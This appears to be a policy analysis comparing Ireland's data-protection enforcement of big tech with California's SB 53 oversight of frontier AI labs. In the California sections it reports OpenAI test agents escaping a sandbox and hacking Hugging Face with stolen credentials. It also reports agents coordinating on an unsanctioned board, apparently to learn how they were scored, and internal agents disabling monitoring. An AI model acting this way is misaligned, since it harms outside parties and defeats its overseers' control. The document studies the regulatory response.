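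Winter's argument depends on injured people being able to react. Shareholders can sell their shares, and they vote on whether the company moves. Someone harmed by an AI model may never have bought anything from the lab, so the lab's owners lose little if its host regulator ignores that person. A host government would therefore have more to gain from weak AI rules than Delaware has from weak shareholder protection.

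### Ireland's dependence on a few American companies

Ireland is more exposed than Delaware because a handful of firms pay most of its corporation tax. The tax brought in €32.9 billion in 2025, almost a third of all Irish tax, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), an annual analysis by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. Ten companies paid 56% of it, and foreign multinationals as a whole paid 87%. These figures exclude a one-off payment that followed a court ruling about Apple.

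Ireland's tax dispute with the European Commission shows how far a government may go for a large taxpayer. In 2016 the Commission decided that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax advantages and ordered it to collect up to €13 billion from the company. Ireland and Apple both appealed, and Ireland spent eight years in court trying to avoid collecting the money before losing in 2024. Irish ministers said they were defending the country's right to set its tax rules, and companies that had chosen Ireland for those rules were presumably following the case.

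*More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026), an analysis for Ireland's budget watchdog, estimates that three corporate groups paid 46% of corporation tax in 2024. Two technology groups paid almost €11 billion. These estimates are rough because the companies' tax returns are secret. The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) names the three. If their share of corporation tax was the same in 2025, they paid around 15% of all Irish tax, before counting their employees' income tax.

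The rule at stake is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Under the GDPR, a company with offices in several countries deals mainly with the authority where it has its main establishment. Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and others have their European headquarters in Ireland. Ireland did not write the law alone and can't weaken it, but its Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for most of the largest technology firms, on behalf of some 450 million people. The DPC also oversees how these firms use Europeans' data to train AI models, and in April 2025 it opened an inquiry into X over this use.

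There is little sign of firms threatening to leave Ireland over privacy. Meta came closest in early 2022, when it told American investors that it might be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if regulators blocked data transfers to the United States. That threat concerned all of Europe, and it did not deter other countries' regulators.

The DPC has some protection from the industry's money. Its budget, €29.12 million in 2025, comes from general taxation, and any fines it collects go to the Irish treasury, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). EU law also requires the government to respect its independence. But ministers set the budget and appoint the commissioners, so the government could make the DPC lenient without interfering in any case.

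### How other countries can overrule Dublin

The GDPR's drafters foresaw that a host regulator might be lenient, or simply wrong, and gave the other countries a way to overrule it. The process works like this:

1. The authority in the host country investigates the company and drafts a decision, including any fine.
2. It sends the draft to the other authorities whose residents the case affects, and they have four weeks to object with reasons.
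3. The host authority can revise its draft to meet an objection. If it disagrees and they cannot compromise, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which every EU country's authority has a vote.
4. The board settles the disputed points and leaves the rest of the draft alone. It needs a two-thirds majority, but if it misses its deadline, a simple majority is enough, as the EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021) sets out.
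5. The host authority issues the final decision under its own name, in line with the board's ruling, and defends it in its own courts.

The host keeps the investigators, the files and the daily contact with the firm. The other countries get no staff inside the firm, but they can reject a weak result.

The first large test came in 2021, when the DPC fined WhatsApp, which Meta owns, €225 million for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021) reports that the DPC had proposed a fine of €30–50 million. Eight authorities objected, and the board instructed the DPC to reassess and raise the fine, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*.

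The next dispute was over personalised advertising, which is central to Meta's business. When the GDPR took effect, Facebook and Instagram stopped relying on users' consent to process data for these ads. They argued instead that the ads were part of a contract that users accepted with the terms of service. The DPC found that Meta had been unclear with users but accepted the contract argument in principle. Ten of the 47 other authorities objected, mainly to the DPC's acceptance of that argument, and the board sided with them in December 2022. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission increases Meta fines to €390m after European ruling* (2023) gives the fines that the DPC first suggested.

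In the third case, the Data Protection Commission found that Meta was illegally transferring Europeans' data to the United States. It proposed ordering Meta to stop but not fining it. According to the commission's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US*, all 47 authorities agreed that Meta had broken the law, but four also wanted a fine. The board agreed that Meta should be fined.

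| Case | Irish draft fine | Authorities objecting | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | 8 | €225 million |
| Facebook advertising, 2022 | €28–36 million | 10 of 47, one of which withdrew | €210 million |
| Instagram advertising, 2022 | About €23 million | 10 of 47 | €180 million |
| Facebook data transfers, 2023 | None | 4 of 47 | €1.2 billion |

The board added a breach to the Facebook and Instagram cases, which accounts for part of the increase, so those drafts and final fines don't punish quite the same conduct. The last fine was the largest under the GDPR at the time. In the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023), the board's chair, Andrea Jelinek, called the fine "a strong signal" to organisations.

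### Was the Irish commission lenient or just mistaken?

The Data Protection Commission's main defence is that these were disagreements about law. On data transfers, it thought a fine on top of the suspension order would go beyond what was proportionate and necessary. On advertising, it thought a personalised service naturally includes personalised advertising. It also points out in its *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* that the board rejected many of the objections and agreed that Meta had breached its duty of transparency.

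Disputes were also rare. By January 2023, regulators had used the override in only six of more than 500 cross-border cases (The Irish Times, 2023). The same article quotes Jelinek saying that the ruling on advertising was not an attack on Ireland. But Ireland was the lead authority in nearly all of the disputed cases, and they concerned some of the biggest companies, so the low count understates how much was in dispute.

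Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose complaint began the Facebook case, told the newspaper that the DPC had tried three times to get its view adopted at European level and had failed each time. In July 2023, the EU's highest court also took a narrow view of the contract argument, in a German case about Meta. So the DPC was probably wrong on the law, but regulators can misread a new law without intending to favour anyone.

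The direction of the mistakes is more suggestive, because in all four cases in the table the other authorities wanted a tougher result than Ireland's DPC did. If the DPC had only been misjudging an unfamiliar law, some of its drafts should have been too harsh. But foreign authorities have little reason to object when a draft is too hard on a company based in Dublin, so such drafts might never have reached the board. The evidence fits a modest bias towards leniency, but it does not show that tax revenue caused it.

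If tax dependence shaped enforcement, the DPC would also go easiest on the companies that pay the most tax. All four disputes centred on Meta, which is not among the three largest taxpayers the newspaper named. Microsoft is one of those three, and in October 2024 the DPC fined its subsidiary LinkedIn €310 million over targeted advertising. None of the large fines described here was against Apple.

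The DPC has recently imposed very large fines without the board forcing it to. Its 2024 fines came to €652 million, including the LinkedIn fine and €251 million for Meta, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million for transferring data to China, after its European peers had agreed. Europe's data authorities issued a total of €1.15 billion in fines that year, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, so Ireland accounted for almost half.

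The override probably helped bring about the change. A regulator that expects its colleagues to publicly reject a lenient draft has good reason not to send one. But the DPC had also gained many more staff and got new leaders in February 2024, and the board adopted common guidelines for calculating fines in 2023.

### What the override does not reach

Large fines have not yet cost the companies much. The DPC has issued more than €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or half of 1%, according to *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (Bracy, 2026). Irish courts must confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it, and companies are fighting 13 of the 15 large decisions. The DPC argues that its orders matter more than its fines, and cites the private default settings it made Instagram and TikTok adopt for users under 18.

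The override adds its own delays. The DPC sent its draft on data transfers to the other authorities in July 2022 and issued the final decision in May 2023. Ten months is tolerable for a fine, but frontier labs release new models several times a year, and a regulator deciding whether a model was safe to release would need an answer in weeks. Companies can also sue over the board's role. The EU's highest court did not rule that WhatsApp could challenge the board's 2021 decision directly until February 2026, four and a half years after the fine, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *WhatsApp can challenge EDPB decision* (2026).

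A board of other regulators improves action against violations more than detection of them. Its members can judge from a file whether a fine is too small, but they can't easily find a violation that the host never investigated. The EDPB tried to address this in 2022, when it told the DPC to carry out a new investigation into how Facebook and Instagram handled sensitive data. The DPC called this a possible overreach and went to court. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC, but it allowed such orders only where the host's analysis has a clearly identified shortcoming, as the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC’s challenge to EDPB powers dismissed* explains. Other countries therefore have much more power to make the host finish an investigation than to make it start one.

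They have no power over who leads the host regulator. In September 2025 the Irish justice minister appointed Niamh Sweeney to a five-year term as the DPC's third commissioner. She had been head of public policy for Facebook in Ireland and then for WhatsApp, and had worked for the payments company Stripe. Her interview panel included a lawyer who had worked for large technology companies, and another candidate filed a complaint about the process, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*. The justice department said it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment.

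Sweeney told a privacy conference in 2026 that scrutiny was appropriate. She said she stays out of decisions on Meta and Stripe matters from her time at each company, which for Meta was 2015 to 2021, and that regulators would benefit from more people with industry experience. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that policy had moved before calling this capture, and none emerged in her first year. The two other commissioners can also outvote her. Still, her recusal covers much of the period in which Meta's largest cases arose, so one of the DPC's three commissioners can't work on some of its most important litigation.

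The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that Ireland had not protected the DPC's independence. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the Commission replied that it takes no part in appointments to the DPC and has no power to act on them.

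## What does California know about its labs, and what has it done?

California's SB 53 requires frontier AI labs to publish some information about their safety practices and send some more to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law does not give Cal OES, the state emergency office that receives reports about frontier AI, the power to demand documents from labs or draft fines against them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has both powers over the technology companies it oversees.

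### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most duties and all civil penalties apply only to large developers.

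The definitions don't mention location, so on paper the law covers a lab in Texas or London as well as one in San Francisco. It also overrides any rules on catastrophic AI risk that Californian cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, so San Francisco, the government closest to OpenAI and Anthropic, can't set its own.

A large developer has four main duties:

1. It publishes a safety framework. This describes how the lab decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The lab must review the framework every year, and it has 30 days to publish and justify any material change.
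2. By the time it releases a new model, it publishes a report on it. The report summarises the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played in them.
3. Every three months it sends Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The lab can set a different schedule if it is reasonable.
4. It reports any critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be a police force rather than Cal OES.

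Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model.

Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the penalty cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

A lab that breaks its own framework breaks California law. But the lab writes the framework and can loosen it later if it publishes a reason, so the state doesn't control how much the lab promises. Labs may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

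SB 53's closest equivalent to soft information is its protection for whistle-blowers. A lab may not forbid staff to tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, and may not punish them for doing so. Large labs must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, although general state law protects other staff who report violations. Closeness probably matters little here, since an engineer can email state officials as easily as federal ones, though she may be more willing to trust an official she has met.

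### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company based in New York. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

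The public therefore learned the facts from OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit. METR works from Berkeley, a few miles from OpenAI, so the investigators came from the local pool of experts, but the state did not employ them.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the break-in triggered none of California's disclosure rules. This is because of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident.

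| Type of critical safety incident | Did the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm (the law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident) | No, the damage was nowhere near that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
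| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The last category is the closest. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and the test was apparently not designed to provoke deception. But the lab is the first to judge whether an incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and no court has yet interpreted the phrase.

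The other three categories require actual harm. An earlier draft of the bill might have covered the break-in, because late changes narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Washington Mutual's examiners faced a similar obstacle before the bank had lost money. A law meant to warn the state about disasters should cover near misses, but SB 53 mostly doesn't.

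Better contacts inside OpenAI might not have helped the state either. Constantin notes that the company's agents had been escaping their test environment for months before the attack, and it seems nobody had stopped them. A lab's staff can only tell officials about problems the staff already know of. An outsider who attacks a lab's monitoring to see what it misses, as METR did at Anthropic in March, is more likely to find such a problem.

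Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. It is hard to know whether they would have done so if OpenAI had kept quiet.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes to the law.

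However, OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covered only conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly but leaves out incidents inside the lab. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's proposal would not have required that report, because no third party was involved.

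Existing law may have required OpenAI to report the problem. Agents that tamper with monitoring during ordinary internal use come much closer to SB 53's deception category than the break-in did. If OpenAI did report it to Cal OES, the report is exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. Because there are so few labs, a summary that hides their identities will contain little information.

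SB 53 also limits who can see the reports. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The law does not mention other states' governments, foreign regulators or the victims of an incident. California has a better reason for secrecy than Massachusetts had over its pharmacy settlement, because an incident report could help hackers. But the law could leave people outside California just as uninformed.

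### The attorney general investigates

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in early September. He already had authority over OpenAI because his department oversees charitable assets in the state and the company's business grew out of a nonprofit, so it needed his approval to restructure in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the resulting agreement bound OpenAI to security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

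At the end of September, Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry was complying with California law.

A company must answer a subpoena whether or not it trusts the official asking, which isn't true of requests for soft information. Hosting still helps, because a company headquartered in California can hardly argue that the state's courts have no authority over it, though it might try that argument against a distant state. This advantage comes from legal jurisdiction, so it would be the same if Bonta's staff worked in San Diego.

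### The September order and two new laws

Newsom signed two laws on outside checks on AI in September. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organisations, which review AI models for safety risks and recommend how to reduce them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

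On 18 September Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on both the criteria for verification organisations and the registry. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and until 1 December 2027 for the work on the registry. Even on this faster schedule, the state will not have criteria until nine months after OpenAI announced the break-in, and labs will probably have released several more models by then.

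The order also asked the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November on whether the state should:

- require large labs to host verification organisations on their premises for regular audits
- have outsiders verify the frameworks and risk assessments that labs file
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, and have an outside organisation keep checking that it works
- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control.

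The first proposal would give access like METR's a legal basis, so that a lab could not end it at will. The last one is an admission that SB 53 missed the incident that prompted the order.

Verification organisations would let California use outside expertise, but state officials would still have to judge which organisations are competent. The fraud convictions at the Massachusetts pharmacy's evaluator show how badly outside evaluation can fail. A licence would help only if the licensing office could tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

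Independence is the other difficulty. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that they could keep working with them. For METR, the pressure comes from needing access rather than money. A verification organisation that also needed a lab's fees would be under more pressure. If labs could choose among several licensed organisations, those organisations would compete for clients, much as Europe's drug agencies did.

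### California sues OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, just under four months after the company announced the break-in. The FDA, by comparison, delayed for years over the Massachusetts pharmacy. The suit accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

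The case relies on two general legal tools, public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. Public nuisance doctrine lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community, and Bonta argues that out-of-control agents could disrupt power grids, hospitals and banks. The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and he claims that OpenAI's public promises about safety misled people. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he is also seeking damages.

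According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also cites the company's October report on disabled monitoring and an OpenAI research report which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state could have got the figure of 80 from OpenAI's publications or from documents the company handed over under subpoena. Neither source would require officials near the lab, though getting a tip from an employee might.

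OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The first point has some merit, given what Anthropic and Meta disclosed in July, but it would be a weak defence in court because similar conduct by competitors does not excuse a company from liability.

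The nuisance claim may be harder to win than the one about misleading statements, because Bonta is relying largely on harm that has not happened yet. California cities and counties used public nuisance law to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint, but that paint was already in people's homes. No court has ruled on either claim.

The suit also weakens labs' incentive to disclose incidents. OpenAI disclosed the break-in although SB 53 did not require it to, and the state is now using the company's disclosures against it. Another lab's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish less. OpenAI may have had little choice in July, because Hugging Face could have gone public, but an incident confined to a lab has no outside victim to reveal it. A reporting duty with real penalties would reduce the problem, because keeping quiet would then carry a legal risk too.

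Governments far from OpenAI can still sue it. Florida's attorney general sued the company in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and at least eight states have sued over the chatbot's effects on users.

### The November proposals

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom published the recommendations his order had requested. They would change most parts of SB 53. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main ones, and Lost Coast Outpost gives more detail.

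| | SB 53 now | November proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each lab writes its own | The state sets a baseline for all developers |
| Outside testing | Labs disclose how far they use it | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours, for more types of incident |
| Shutdown | The state has no power to order one | Labs must show they can shut a model down, and the state can order it in an emergency |
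| AI that designs its successors | No specific rule | The state can cap it, and labs disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development |
| Whistle-blowers | Employees whose job involves the risk of critical incidents | Contractors and former employees too |

The state would also license verification organisations and could revoke the licences of any that lacked independence or skill. It would consider assigning these organisations to labs itself. That would address the pressure Saurous described, since an organisation could not lose a client by annoying it.

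One proposal would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers and others who can't afford their own, through a surcharge on the fees that labs pay their auditors. This would give the state a small financial interest in more auditing, which is a better incentive than most industry funding creates. But CalCompute's users would also have a reason to oppose anything that drove the labs away.

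The shutdown power is the clearest example of what a host government can do that others can't. A lab may run its models in data centres in several states, but the people who can switch them off mostly work at its headquarters. A court in San Francisco can order those people to act and punish them if they refuse. The power would be harder to use well, because officials might have only hours to decide whether a model was dangerous, and a mistaken order would cut off every business and hospital that relied on it.

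So far these are only recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) collects reactions to the plan, nearly all favourable. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on it, said a lab's staff cafeteria gets more oversight than its models. But the governor's office gathered most of these statements, so they are a poor guide to how much opposition a bill would face.

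Congress could also make much of this irrelevant. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and a comprehensive federal AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic is before Congress. Short of that, SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own.

### Who reads the reports?

Cal OES coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, wildfires and floods. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) puts its proposed 2026–27 budget at $3 billion, with 1,914 posts. About 80% of the money is for grants and disaster funding, and the rest goes mainly to emergency management and communications, including the 911 phone system. The agenda's overview does not mention AI among the significant programmes, and none of the agency's nine divisions is devoted to it. But the agency oversees the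 state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff would be well placed to understand an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

Its record on large technology projects is poor. In its 2018–19 budget request, Cal OES first asked for money to move 911 calls to a digital system, which it expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. It has since spent $456.6 million and now expects to finish in 2030. Running a phone network is a different job from judging a lab's risk assessment, but the committee's staff also found that the agency's earlier updates had omitted or played down significant problems. That is more worrying, because legislators will depend on the same agency to tell them each year what the labs have reported.

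SB 53 requires Cal OES to review labs' incident reports but gives it no right to enter a lab, question its staff or test a model. Bank examiners have the equivalent powers over banks.

Bonta's department has far more capacity to act, with a proposed budget of $1.3 billion and 6,093 posts, and legal sections for consumer protection, antitrust and cybercrime. In the simple model of detection times action, California looks weak on detection and fairly strong on action, the reverse of what both supporters and critics of host regulators would predict. But one case is not enough to establish a pattern. The break-in was already national news when Bonta acted, so going easy on OpenAI would have been harder to defend than if only the state had known about the problem.

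California's legislators also lack expertise. In October, News From The States reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) that they were still learning what AI evaluators do, a month after creating a system to certify the evaluators.

### Where California's experts come from

If being near the labs gave California better advice, its advisers should mostly be local, but two of the four outside experts who advised on the November proposals work on the East Coast. Alondra Nelson is at the Institute for Advanced Study in New Jersey, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University in Maryland. Of the other two, Reich is at Stanford, close to the labs, and Jason Goldman held early product jobs at Google and Twitter. Any government could have consulted the same people if they thought it had the power to use their advice. California had that power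 because the labs are there, which may explain why national experts were willing to help.

The most detailed study of how to run SB 53 also came largely from outside the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, describes the law as a response to a dilemma about evidence. AI changes so fast that rules written early may be wrong, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. SB 53 relies on labs to design and disclose their own safety practices, and on public bodies to check what they disclose. Evidence from the disclosures and checks should then inform later rules.

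This is a sensible defence of a modest law, but it depends on the state's ability to check the labs. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Events in the summer of 2026 support both points. The state learned of the most important incident so far from a voluntary disclosure, and a nonprofit did the first outside investigation. Singer and colleagues also argue that early choices, such as how detailed a lab's framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first, matter well beyond California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

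Six of the report's 18 writers and advisers had changed employer by the time it came out. Michael Chen left Oxford for Cal OES, which at least shows that the agency can recruit AI policy specialists from far away. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, joined OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who made the comparison of drug and gun regulators, joined Anthropic. The other three went to a charitable funder or a research institute.

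Cuéllar's move matters most because he had helped design the state's approach. He co-led the group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and legislators cited in SB 53. By November 2026 he was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He gave the company's response to the state's new proposals, saying it was encouraged that they had advanced the debate on issues such as independent evaluation.

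Nobody has shown that either man shaped his advice to suit a future employer, so none of this is evidence of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Regulatory schooling, as in banking, is a more ordinary explanation, because SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States and labs need people who understand it. California still loses something when such people leave, because a lab that hires them learns how the state's advisers think and where they see weak points in the law.

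Another contributor, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce could apply for certification under SB 813, and the state would then be judging an applicant whose staff had helped advise on how California should check the labs. The state will soon have to manage this kind of conflict. Disclosing such ties would be easy, but excluding everyone who has them would be much harder in so small a field.

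## Does AI tax money soften California's rules?

California taxes the AI boom mainly through workers' pay. Large technology companies give many employees restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that arrive in instalments, often monthly or quarterly. When an instalment arrives, the employee owes income tax on the shares' value that day, as if it were salary. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, says the employer usually sells some of the shares and sends the money to the tax authorities. If a company's share price doubles, its engineers pay roughly twice as much state tax on the same number of shares.

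### How much does the state depend on it?

In 2025, stock pay at the biggest technology firms accounted for about 10% of the income tax withheld by California employers, up from just over 6% three years earlier, CalMatters (2026) reported. In early December 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) put the share at about 13%, or roughly $14 billion a year from ten companies. Nearly 40% of the year's growth in withholding came from stock pay at these companies.

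The governor proposed spending $248 billion from the state's General Fund in 2026–27, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *State Budget Condition* (2026). Tax on stock pay at ten companies would cover a little under 6% of that. This is far below the 31% Delaware gets from registered companies, and below the roughly 15% of Irish tax that three American firms pay. The 6% is a minimum, though, because it leaves out tax on the same employees' salaries and on gains from shares they sell, as well as the companies' own corporation tax.

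Most of the $14 billion comes from companies whose main business isn't training frontier models. California's five most valuable technology companies are Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta. Nvidia and Broadcom sell chips, and Apple sells phones and computers. Google and Meta train frontier models but earn most of their revenue from advertising. A law that burdened the labs would threaten this tax money mainly by slowing the AI spending that has lifted the chipmakers' share prices.

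Anthropic is the clearest case of a single lab generating a large sum in tax. Its November share offering raised a record $81.3 billion (Ruwitch 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold a combined $232 billion of equity (Compton 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The Legislative Analyst's Office attributes about $1 billion of November's withholding to the offering. That is around $190,000 per employee but only 0.4% of the General Fund, and the state will receive it once.

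Facebook's much smaller offering in 2012 brought California about $1.3 billion, according to RTTNews (2026). Stanciuc (2026) explains in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* why AI companies may bring in less tax than their size suggests. Many of their employees' shares vest with time alone, so the employees have already paid tax on them, whereas Facebook's employees owed the tax only after the company went public. Some employees have also sold shares in tender offers, which private companies arrange so that staff can cash out early. The very rich can borrow against their shares instead of selling them, and their heirs then owe no tax on the shares' growth in value.

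California will collect more tax as Anthropic's remaining stock vests and its staff sell shares. If the state could tax the whole $232 billion at its top rate of 13.3%, it would collect about $31 billion. It will get much less than that, spread over many years, but the sum is large enough for a governor to notice.

### What happens if the boom ends?

California has already committed much of this money. Newsom's last budget, signed in June 2026, relied largely on AI revenue to put off major health care cuts, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026). In November, voters also made a higher income tax on top earners permanent, which ties the budget more closely to people who receive stock pay.

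The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) cautiously assumes that revenue will be somewhat weaker than recent trends suggest. It forecasts a $2 billion shortfall at the end of 2027–28, widening to $15 billion a year by 2028–29. Gabe Petek, who heads the office, said closing the gap would require either a new tax bigger than the one on top earners or ending essentially every service expansion since 2019–20. Yu reports that if the stock market crashed in 2027, the deficit would reach $35 billion a year by 2028–29, more than the state's reserves could cover.

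Forecasts of this kind are often badly wrong. In 2020 the state planned for a $54 billion budget problem caused by the pandemic, and a year later it had a $47 billion surplus, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *From Pandemic to AI Boom* (2026). Still, it is clear enough that California has far more to fear from a general fall in technology shares than from the departure of any one lab.

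A politician worried about losing tax revenue tied to AI share prices would resist some rules more than others. An incident report costs the labs very little and is unlikely to move anyone's share price. A cap on how far labs may use AI to design its successors could make investors doubt the growth they are paying for, including growth in chip sales. So if tax dependence softens California's rules, it should first soften those most likely to lower share prices. But that dependence also gives the state some reason to prevent a disaster, since one that people traced to a lab could itself cause a crash.

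### The veto of SB 1047

The best evidence for leniency is Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill, by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had passed the legislature in August. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have imposed duties on companies that supplied the computing power and given a new state Board of Frontier Models an oversight role.

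The California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes early on that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom's stated objections were about the bill's design. He wrote that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system (Fortune, 2024). He did not cite tax revenue as a reason for the veto.

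Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that Newsom had criticised the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. The reply is clever but weak, since a bill can be too strict with harmless uses of large models and still miss dangerous small ones. The harder question for Newsom was why he didn't ask the legislature for a better-targeted bill with the same powers.

The bill's opponents talked about the local economy more openly than Newsom did. OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to the law firm Linklaters. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that London Breed, then San Francisco's mayor, warned that it would hurt the city's economy, and that venture capital firms hired lobbyists to fight it. Members of Congress from California wrote of "unnecessary risks for California's economy", according to Roll Call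 (2024). After the veto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom for siding with economic growth.

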